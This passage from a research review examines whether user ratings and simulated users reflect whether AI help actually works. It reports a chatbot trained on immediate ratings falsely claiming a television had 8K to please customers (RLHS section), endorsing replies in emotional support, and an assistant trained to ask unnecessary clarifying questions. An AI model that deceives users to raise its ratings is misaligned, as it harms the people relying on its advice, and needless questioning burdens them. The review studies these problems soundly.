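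Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors, but their choices had followed effort. Across the 16 scenarios, how often people wanted help had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with effort and about zero with urgency.

Lai and colleagues describe this as a complete inversion, which is too strong. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they considered the two almost equally important. Urgency may also have had opposite effects for different emails, which could cancel out in the average. People seemed keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unusual ones. That pattern was not statistically significant, but with 16 scenarios the study could easily have missed a real effect.

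The mismatch between people's stated reasons and their choices had a modest practical effect. A rule that weighted the factors as people had ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from people's behaviour. The study didn't measure whether AI help led to better or faster emails, so it doesn't show whether people's choices matched results. A rubric for plans could have the same mismatch if it is built from what people say they value. Estimating the weights from actual choices, as Li and colleagues did for recovery plans, avoids this problem but still leaves out results.

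### Emotional support that seems equally helpful

A rating can also miss a difference in the help itself. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models rated how much each reply comforted the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

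Both roles made the replies more comforting. The friend endorsed the person's view more than the default reply did and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist did the opposite. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues worry that frequent endorsement could strengthen an upsetting interpretation that may not be true.

The researchers showed a sample of 90 replies to 94 adults without clinical training. The adults rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, giving the friend's replies an average of 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. They also looked for specific behaviours using a simplified version of the models' checklist. Of the 30 instances where two clinically trained raters had both identified endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 (60%).

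The equal ratings may be correct, because the study did not follow anyone to see which replies left them better off. The lay raters were also reading about other people's problems, not seeking support for their own. The trained raters often disagreed with one another about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that if endorsement matters, ordinary helpfulness ratings are unlikely to reveal it.

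Model judges did better at this task. Their scores for endorsement agreed with the trained raters' average at a kappa of about 0.64, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. A model judge may therefore be useful for finding a specific behaviour in a plan, such as a step that combines several searches, even if it can't predict which plan will help more.

### Alerts that people rated well and used well

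In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) found that ratings and performance moved together. Their 114 participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers from four drones and had to click any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and had three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either most of these problems or only a few, and a voice assistant gave alerts during the scene.

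One group had an assistant that announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose, and it often ran out of time before the last ones. The other group's assistant took the briefing into account. If a participant already expected trouble with drone 3, it said only "battery low" and used the time saved to warn about something else.

Participants with the second assistant caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. They also called their assistant helpful after 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the other group. Participants in both groups never saw their scores or knew that there was another assistant, so they had to judge from what happened in the scene.

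They could probably do this because many of the first assistant's failures were noticeable. It gave no alerts for the problems that arose latest in a scene, and participants caught only 47% of those, compared with 89.5% when they used the second assistant. A participant who found a critical number without the assistant's help, or saw one too late, had direct evidence that the assistant had missed it.

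General opinions distinguished the two assistants less well than asking whether the assistant had helped in the last 17 seconds. In a questionnaire at the end, the two groups gave their assistants similar ratings for competence and trustworthiness. People who thought well of AI tools in general tended to rate their own assistant as more competent, whichever one they had.

This compares two groups, so it doesn't show that individuals who performed better gave higher ratings. The better assistant could also have been more pleasant to listen to. The evidence would be more convincing if helpfulness ratings differed most in scenes with short briefings, where the second assistant improved performance by 11.5 points instead of 3.3.

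### When judgement tracks results

Quick feedback helps if it shows whether the choice was good. Participants in the drone study gave a rating seconds after a scene in which they might have seen the assistant fail. METR's programmers knew within hours how long each task had taken, but they never saw how long it would have taken without AI.

People also need to be able to see errors. Running an experiment shows that a method doesn't work, and an unannounced battery failure is visible on the screen. But a sympathetic reply that reinforces a false belief may look just like one that doesn't.

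Good judgement seems to depend on having made many similar choices and learned how each turned out. Experience of the subject is not enough. METR's programmers knew their projects well, and most of the experts who predicted research results had published on the topic they judged. GPT-4.1 had presumably read a great deal about AI research, but it predicted results well only after extra training on 6,000 pairs with the winner marked. METR's staff, who knew that programmers had previously overestimated their speed, made the most cautious estimates in its survey.

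These conditions come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Only the TasteVal test with hidden scores changed the feedback while keeping the problems the same, and it tested models rather than people. Researchers could test the effect of feedback directly by having people choose between many pairs of plans and telling half of the participants, after each choice, which plan had worked better for others. They could then see whether that half began to choose more helpful plans on new questions.

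## Simulated users compared with real ones

Simulated users have to replace people both in taking part in the task and in rating the help afterward. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the two roles in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

### A simulated customer

Much of the evidence comes from tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model normally plays the customer. Each task has an instruction for the customer, a database of orders or bookings, and company rules for the agent to follow. In one retail task, the customer wants to change the desk lamp in an order to the cheapest one available, get the difference on a gift card, and know the total refund. Only the customer sees this instruction, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants. The agent has tools for looking up and changing orders.

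When the conversation ends, a program scores the agent. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the score is 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. This measures a result rather than an opinion, but the result depends on the customer as well as the agent. If the customer forgets to mention the gift card, even a very good agent may fail.

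### Simulated students and writers

The most favourable evidence comes from SimulatorArena. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, about half on maths tutoring and half on document writing. For each conversation, a simulator then talked to the same assistant in the person's place, and GPT-4o rated the new conversation on the 1-to-10 scale the person had used.

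Given only the task and some background, the simulators were wordy and polite. Their tutoring messages averaged about 90 words, compared with about 16 for real students. The researchers then added a profile of each person, which GPT-4o extracted from the real conversation. A profile could describe how often a student asked for clarification, how fully they answered questions and how confident they seemed. With the best kind of profile for each task, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

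Those correlations are between group averages. Dou and colleagues grouped the conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups of about 16 conversations for each task. They also calculated the correlation for single conversations and for the nine assistants overall.

| Rank correlation with human ratings | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
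|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Even the simulators with profiles put only about 63% of pairs of single conversations in the same order as people did, excluding ties. For the 27 tutoring groups, the figure was about 79%.

Averaging can produce a difference like this even if a simulator can't distinguish one person from another. Suppose 20% of the variation in both sets of ratings comes from differences between groups, which the simulator reproduces exactly, and the other 80% is unrelated between the two sets. The correlation for single conversations is then 0.2. Averaging 16 conversations divides the unrelated part by 16, so the correlation between group averages is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/16), or 0.8. A high correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence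 that a simulator can predict how well a particular person will do.

Averaging doesn't help much when the assistants are about equally good. In document writing, people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, with 51 conversations each, so the human ranking of those seven was itself uncertain. The simulators could identify the two assistants that people rated clearly lower, but could not rank the other seven. A developer comparing two versions of the same assistant is more likely to see small differences like these.

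GPT-4o's ratings also limit these results. When it rated the real conversations, its averages had a correlation of 0.83 with people's in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing. The correlation for simulated students was 0.77, close to the 0.83 that GPT-4o reached with real ones.

### Whether the simulated student gets the right answer

Dou and colleagues also compared the simulator's final answers in tutoring with those of real students. Macro F1, which averages how well the simulator reproduced students' correct answers and their wrong ones, rose from 0.61 without a profile to 0.67 with one. The separate scores for right and wrong answers imply that the simulator with a profile matched the real student's result in about 69% of conversations.

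About 66% of the real students answered correctly, so predicting that everyone would succeed would have been right almost as often as the simulator. The simulator was still more useful, because it reproduced some of the failures. It may also have matched a student's result about as often as another person would have. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of them one succeeded while the other failed.

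The simulators had an advantage that could disappear with a new assistant. Each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was about to repeat, so it could reflect how well that conversation had gone. If a poor tutor frustrated a patient student, the profile might describe someone who is easily frustrated. That would help the simulator reproduce the student's low rating of that tutor, but it could also make the simulator rate a better tutor too low.

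In document writing, telling the simulator only the rough length of the person's messages raised the correlation to 0.71, as high as the full profile did. In tutoring, it raised the correlation only to 0.66, so other habits seem to matter more there. The researchers tried about ten versions on the same conversations, so the best of them would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

### Real customers in four countries

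Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much tau-bench results depend on the model playing the customer. They used GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed customer models between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

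The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Each person did four of 18 tasks. To choose these, the researchers ran the agent with a simulated customer five times on each retail task, then picked three tasks where it never succeeded, three where it succeeded once, and so on up to five. The agent therefore succeeded in 50% of the simulated runs on the 18 tasks, compared with 45.2% of the time with the US participants.

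Those averages are close, but the gaps were larger when tasks were grouped by difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator three times in five, it succeeded with US participants 39.0% of the time. The average gap across all difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points, ignoring direction. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones.

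Some of this gap would appear even if the simulator behaved exactly like a person. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is 20%, all five runs will fail about a third of the time, and the task will be counted as one the agent always fails. The agent would then do better in new runs with either a person or the simulator. In a later test, the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. They attribute this to the new instruction, but five more runs with the old instruction might also have moved many tasks, and would show how much of the 15 points is due to chance.

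The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem, because all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mainly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The simulator's average of 50% was close to the first group's rate and about 11 points above the second's.

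Among participants over 55, the rates were 52% and 33%, although the second group had only 22 people. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't separate their effects. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 43% to 47% of the time in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries were small enough to be chance.

Adjusting the simulator reduced the gap for some groups but not others. The simulator had used polite expressions in 39% of its turns, about twice as often as people. Asking it to be less polite reduced the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for Indian participants, made little difference for Nigerians and increased it by 8.6 points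 for Kenyans. With only 18 tasks, some of these changes may be due to chance, but they give developers little reason to expect one instruction to work for everyone.

### Thirty-one simulators and a fidelity score

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three human conversations for each of the 165 retail and airline tasks. They compared the results with those of 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

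Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: style of communication, how the customer gives information, how the customer handles uncertainty and clarification, and reactions to errors. A program calculates them by counting features of the messages, such as polite words or very short turns. For each feature, it compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

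score = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Its politeness score is 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success with the simulator matches its success with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers defined a task's difficulty by averaging over all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator should matter less than in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. The last score compares answers to a survey about the agent, including whether it completed the task, how efficient it was and whether the customer would use it again.

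The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. More capable models were not necessarily better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Four models trained to act like users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The human score may be slightly too high. People scored 97.4 on the survey part, which would require different people to give almost identical ratings. Dou and colleagues found that two people who used the same assistant for the same task usually gave it different ratings, so the 97.4 may come from averages rather than single conversations. Even if people had scored 75 on this part, similar to the simulators, their overall index would still have been about 89.

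The index also leaves out a lot. It compares average behaviour, so a simulator could use the right number of polite words while asking for the wrong lamp. The score for reactions to errors counts angry words and changes of approach in all messages, whether or not the agent had made an error. All six parts have equal weight, whatever the developer wants to know. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall, but the agent's success rates with it were nearly as close to those with real people as the rates for different groups of people were to one another. A developer who only wants to estimate success rates might do better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with the top-scoring simulator.

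### An easier customer and a kinder rater

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave a higher success rate than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated customers tend to give more information early and complain less when something goes wrong.

In one retail task, a participant wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed only those, and the agent failed to find the account. The participant tried again and later replied "I am not sure" to a question about the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight. This is a chosen example, but overall, 29% of people's turns had three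 words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

When the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as the participants, it rated the agent as much more human-like, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed. Because some of its ratings were higher than the participants' and others were lower, subtracting the same amount from all of them would not correct them.

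Participants also disagreed with the database check. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that failed the check (a score of 0), and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs that passed (a score of 1). They were therefore about as likely to report success when a run failed the check as when it passed.

One possible reason is that company rules forbid what the customer wants in some tasks, so the agent passes by refusing. Of the runs where participants reported that a rule had prevented success, 81% had passed the check. The check can also reject a reasonable alternative solution, and other researchers have found faults in some of tau-bench's tasks and scoring. Participants could also be wrong, since someone who reads that the exchange is complete may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong lamp. The 70.6% figure therefore doesn't show that the agent helped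 in all those runs.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct the simulators' behaviour with a new prompt, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

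This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might work. The profiles in SimulatorArena worked better, perhaps because each described a particular person. The new prompt gave every simulated customer the same general advice, and a model that follows such advice in every conversation can easily overdo it.

### Testing the tests

A developer choosing a simulator needs to know whether measures like these would reveal a bad one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately putting ten faults into simulators. They started with real sessions in which people had used agents to make things such as websites, games and documents. A simulator took over from the real user after the opening request, once in its normal form and once with a fault.

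| Fault | What the simulated user did |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excused one agent's errors and praised it more warmly |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stayed critical of a new agent because the original one had disappointed the user |
| Approving broken work | Accepted results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | Stopped after about half the real user's number of messages |
| Telling everything at once | Gave all the requirements in the first two messages |
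| Wrong goal | Steered the agent toward a similar but different product |
| Lost requirements | Worked from a profile with no list of firm requirements |
| Changed manner | Wrote in a style unlike the real user's |
| Doing the agent's job | Diagnosed faults and suggested fixes |
| Changed language | Switched to another language after the opening request |

The researchers then applied four existing sets of measures. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in the set gave the faulty sessions reliably lower scores. The measures from SimulatorArena and those from SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, each detected six faults. Those from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. No existing set detected favouritism, which matters a lot to anyone using simulators to compare agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues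 designed their own set, which detected all ten faults.

Simulated users who approved broken work nearly always scored better on VISTA's measures of consistency. A user who accepts everything can stay consistent with a description of their goals while giving the agent no useful feedback.

The researchers knew the ten faults when they designed their measures, so the perfect result doesn't show how well the measures would catch a new one. Zero out of ten is also a harsh result for the User-Sim Index, because the test left out its scores for task success and ratings, and the index was built around customer service. The new measure caught the favouritism fault and SimulatorArena's missed it, but their results were close. The fault lowered the agreement between simulated and real rankings by 0.04 on the new measure, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08, and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, with an interval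 that just included zero.

All eight researchers list an affiliation with Arena, a company that ranks AI models by people's votes and so has an interest in showing that simulators can't easily replace those votes. The failures of the existing measures are still informative, because the faults are easy to describe and another team could repeat the test.

Detecting a fault across many sessions is also much easier than recognising one bad session. The best of the new measures for single sessions scored a normal session above a faulty one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cutoff strict enough to remove 95% of the faulty sessions would also have removed 90% of the normal ones. A developer could use this measure to compare two simulators over hundreds of sessions, but not to remove individual bad conversations from a collection.

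Similar failures occurred without any deliberate fault. In one session, a simulated user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced image files for the logo and banner, while another supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In a different session, a real user had complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated one named the faulty line of code and explained how to change it, which left the agent much less work to do.

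Finally, the researchers used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared the rankings with one from real users. The SimulatorArena method put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. Of the researchers' own simulators, the one with the best overall score matched real users on 26 pairs, although it was better at reproducing users' behaviour and keeping to their goals. With nine agents, this difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that the most realistic simulator is also the best at comparing agents. The real-user ranking was based on about 1,000 sessions per agent, with users' reactions classified by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as satisfied or dissatisfied, so it reflects how pleased people seemed, which is not always how well the agent had done.

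### Why the results differ

SimulatorArena mainly tested whether simulators could rank nine assistants. The two tau-bench studies each gave people only one agent, so they show that simulated success rates can be wrong, but not whether a simulator would choose the wrong agent. A simulator that overstated every agent's success rate by 14 points would still rank the agents correctly.

If a simulator helped some agents more than others, it would make their ranking less accurate. Suppose one agent asks customers for missing details and another guesses. Real customers often leave out details, so the agent that asks would succeed more often with them. With a simulator that provides every detail at the start, the two agents might do equally well. Running more conversations would not fix this, because they would all share the error. The error could do more damage if developers also used the simulator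 to train the agent.

Choosing between plans is likely to be harder than ranking assistants. The two castle plans came from the same language model and differ by one step, so they are more like the seven writing assistants with nearly equal ratings than like a strong assistant and a weak one. A simulated reader of the castle plans would also have to act as if it had never heard of Linnaeus, whereas a simulated customer only has to withhold details given in its instructions. None of these studies tested whether a simulator can feign this ignorance well enough to show which plan would help a real person.

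### People playing customers

The people in the tau-bench studies were playing customers too. They had no lamp to exchange and no money to lose, so they had less reason to check the agent's work or get angry about a mistake. They also had to remember someone else's wishes, so they may miss a condition in the instruction that a real customer would know, such as which lamp she wants.

Seshadri and colleagues found signs of this when they read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% with simulators. Some of the people's mistakes, such as misunderstanding a question, would also happen in real life, but others may come only from acting out an instruction. The gap between the 63.6% success rate with people and the 77.8% rate with the most favourable simulator may therefore reflect participants'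 mistakes as well as simulators' cooperation.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants played their part poorly. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. If it tended to reject unusual but genuine behaviour, the remaining participants would look more alike than real customers do, which would raise the human score on the index.

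Participants in SimulatorArena had more genuine goals because they chose their own maths problem or document topic, although they were still working for pay. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used sessions from people making things they wanted, but had no answer key or expected database for checking who succeeded. Researchers could get closer to having both real goals and a way to measure success by recruiting customers who need to change real orders, then checking a week later whether the right item had arrived.

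## Training on simulated users and simulated results

A simulator that misrepresents real users might still be good enough to train an assistant, because the rewards only have to push the assistant in a helpful direction. Researchers can check this by testing the trained assistant with people, but many instead test it with the simulator that trained it or with a model judge.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that training an assistant with a simulated user greatly improved its scores in simulation but produced no detectable gain with people. They trained a small assistant in conversations with a larger language model told to play a user. Model judges scored the conversations, and the assistant's average score with this simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People then worked on a blog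 post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, choosing at each turn between a reply from the trained assistant and one from the original. The trained assistant won 50.6% of these comparisons, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

### Ratings given too early

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is the fullest test of training on simulated results. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution but can't see the products' details, while the shop's chatbot can. Television A has 8K and costs $1,860, B costs $1,010 with no resolution listed, and C has 8K and costs $1,438. A chatbot trained on judgements made at the end of the conversation told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A customer who rates the chatbot at that point still believes they have found a bargain.

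Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility as the sum of everything good or bad that follows the conversation, with later rewards counting less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. An immediate rating reflects the utility the customer expects, given what she believes after the conversation. The chatbot can raise that rating by guiding her to a better television or by making her more optimistic about a bad one. Training rewards both equally, and the second may be easier.

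RLHS removes the reward for false optimism by adding two steps before the judgement. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K. An evaluator then judges which of two shops gave better service. The world model doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence, so the chatbot can change the outcome only by changing what the customer does.

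The researchers also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator must see. If she sees N steps of what follows two conversations, the unseen remainder can change the difference in their utility by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and below 0.05 when N is 50. An evaluator who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula and sees far enough ahead will therefore choose almost as if she had seen everything. But the proof assumes that what she sees is what would really happen, so it covers only the error from stopping too soon and doesn't show how accurate a simulation has to be.

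### A shopping assistant tested on people

For the experiments, the researchers wrote descriptions of ten kinds of product, each with eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. Llama-3.1 70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and its choices between pairs of conversations provided 10,000 training examples. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In the television example, B scores −1, C scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

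A chatbot based on Llama-2 7B, trained by reinforcement learning on immediate judgements, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have done better buying nothing. When the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging, the trained chatbot's satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but its customers' utility rose to 0.18. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

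They then recruited 200 people for ten of the shopping scenarios. Each person asked one of two chatbots based on Llama-3 8B about the required feature or the price, and received replies generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

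| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference in utility is 0.59, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was better. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, the first rating had no detectable correlation with utility.

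The participants were not spending their own money, they shopped for requirements the researchers had assigned, and there were only ten scenarios. Still, the researchers measured utility by the features of the product each person chose rather than by opinion. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated results to help people, at least where the results are easy to simulate.

### When the simulated result is wrong

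Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do less harm than errors in the customer's expectations, because the chatbot has no incentive to cause the world model's errors. They are right about the incentive, but training can still reward recommendations that the world model wrongly predicts will turn out well. For example, if the world model assumed that unlisted features were usually present, the chatbot would learn to recommend televisions like B, even without lying about them.

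To test a weaker world model, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own underlying 7-billion-parameter model. Average utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference small enough to be chance, and was still far above −0.71. This is encouraging, but the question was easy because the product description shows whether a television has 8K.

Predicting what happens when someone follows a plan is much harder. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that predict the results of actions in text. In simple text games, such models can predict a single step with about 99% accuracy. If errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is about 82%. Web pages are longer and less regular, and the survey reports that one otherwise competitive method of predicting how they change loses accuracy fastest as plans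 get longer. For the castle plans, a world model would have to guess what a stranger types into the search tool and which page comes back. An agent that runs the search doesn't have to guess which page comes back.

The simulated customer could also be wrong. Liang and colleagues checked it by asking 30 people which of two shops they preferred in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 70%.

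Even an accurate simulation can leave out something important. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated results mentioned only the $950 one. She bought it, and the racks were adjustable, so she saw no reason to complain. Like METR's programmers, she never saw the alternative, so she didn't know she had overpaid by $180. Simulation makes this fairly easy to fix, because a developer can show the evaluator what would have happened with every option, including both plans when the evaluator is comparing two.

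### Rewarding a question for the answer it brings

A clarifying question is useful only if the user's answer leads to something better. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary assistant immediately wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. An assistant trained with the paper's method first asked which options the user wanted, and its final program passed every test. A model judge that looked only at the first replies preferred the ordinary assistant's complete program to the question.

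CollabLLM judges a reply by what happens next. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − a penalty for length + a model judge's rating of engagement.

Task success is measured against a target that the simulated user has and the assistant doesn't, such as an original article or a set of tests for the code. Looking two turns ahead balanced performance and cost well.

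This training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% for the original model. It asked on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama-3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained version. About 57% of those with the trained assistant gave their document a top rating, compared with 39% of those with the original. The paper's headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction appears to be the difference between these percentages. The figures imply about 60 people per assistant, so the difference is borderline statistically significant.

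People with the trained assistant also finished 10.4% sooner than those with the original and 15.6% sooner than those with the prompted version. This measured benefit may come mainly from having less to read, since everyone had to complete at least eight turns. The trial gives some evidence that people worked faster and were happier with what they wrote. Only the participants rated the documents, so there is no evidence that other readers would have found them better.

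Suh and colleagues based their study on CollabLLM's procedure but found no benefit from training with a role-played user. Their judges gave each conversation an overall score, whereas CollabLLM compared the finished work with a target and penalised length, so its reward may have been harder to raise through style alone. The studies also used assistants of different sizes, and Suh and colleagues had participants compare replies side by side, so the reason for the different results is uncertain.

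### Simulators trained on real users

A developer can simulate users by training a model on what users write, instead of telling an assistant to act like one. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model, UserLM, to predict the person's messages. UserLM receives the conversation so far and a short summary of what the person wants, and it learns when to end the conversation. The summary is deliberately vague because the model would simply repeat a detailed one. Training worked better when it started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

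GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, which may be right, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o. UserLM revealed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and was much more likely to add its own demands, such as forbidding certain built-in functions. Real users also leave things out and change their minds, but if UserLM does so more often, the 57.4% figure underestimates how well GPT-4o would do with them.

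Suh and colleagues provide better evidence that this kind of simulator is useful. They trained one on real conversations in a similar way, then used it to train another copy of their assistant, keeping everything else the same. They also tested both assistants with a new simulator trained on a separate collection of real conversations.

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with simulator based on real users |
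|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user, judges' score | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| New simulator, judges' score | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People, comparisons won against the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-played user, but the second does clearly better with the new simulator. People also preferred the second assistant, choosing it over the first in 57.3% of comparisons. A developer could use an unfamiliar simulator as a cheap check before recruiting participants. The check could indicate which assistant is better but not by how much, because the first assistant gained 12 points with the new simulator and nothing with people.

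The improvement was also limited to certain kinds of work. On a test that scores replies to real requests against checklists, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored about 13 points higher on creative writing than the one trained with the role-played user, but showed no clear advantage in maths or coding. It seems to have become better at giving users what they wanted, with little change in its ability to solve problems. One participant who preferred it praised its bold headings. This is a reason for caution about plans, because people can also like those for their appearance.

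Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained HumanLM to predict what a particular person thinks as well as how they write. The model learned to describe the person's likely beliefs, goals, values, emotions, position and manner of communicating, and another model scored each description against what the person had actually written. In a test with 111 people, each participant wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated versions. HumanLM's version was the most similar for 41% of participants, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two models' versions.

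In the same research, models trained only to imitate people's writing did worst, often expressing the opposite opinion. This is consistent with the success of imitation in the study by Suh and colleagues, who needed a realistic variety of users rather than an accurate prediction of one person's views. HumanLM's advantage over the best alternative was smallest for conversations with AI assistants, where it scored 6.1 out of 100 and the alternative scored 5.8.

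Neither model was convincing as a customer. On the index that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used to compare simulated customers with people, UserLM scored 62.0 and HumanLM 46.9, both well below GPT-4o-mini, which was given only a prompt. The version of HumanLM tested was trained on opinions from Reddit, which are very unlike requests to change an order. Data from real people seem to help mainly when those people were doing something similar to the task being simulated, so a developer who wants to simulate people following plans would probably need records of people doing that.

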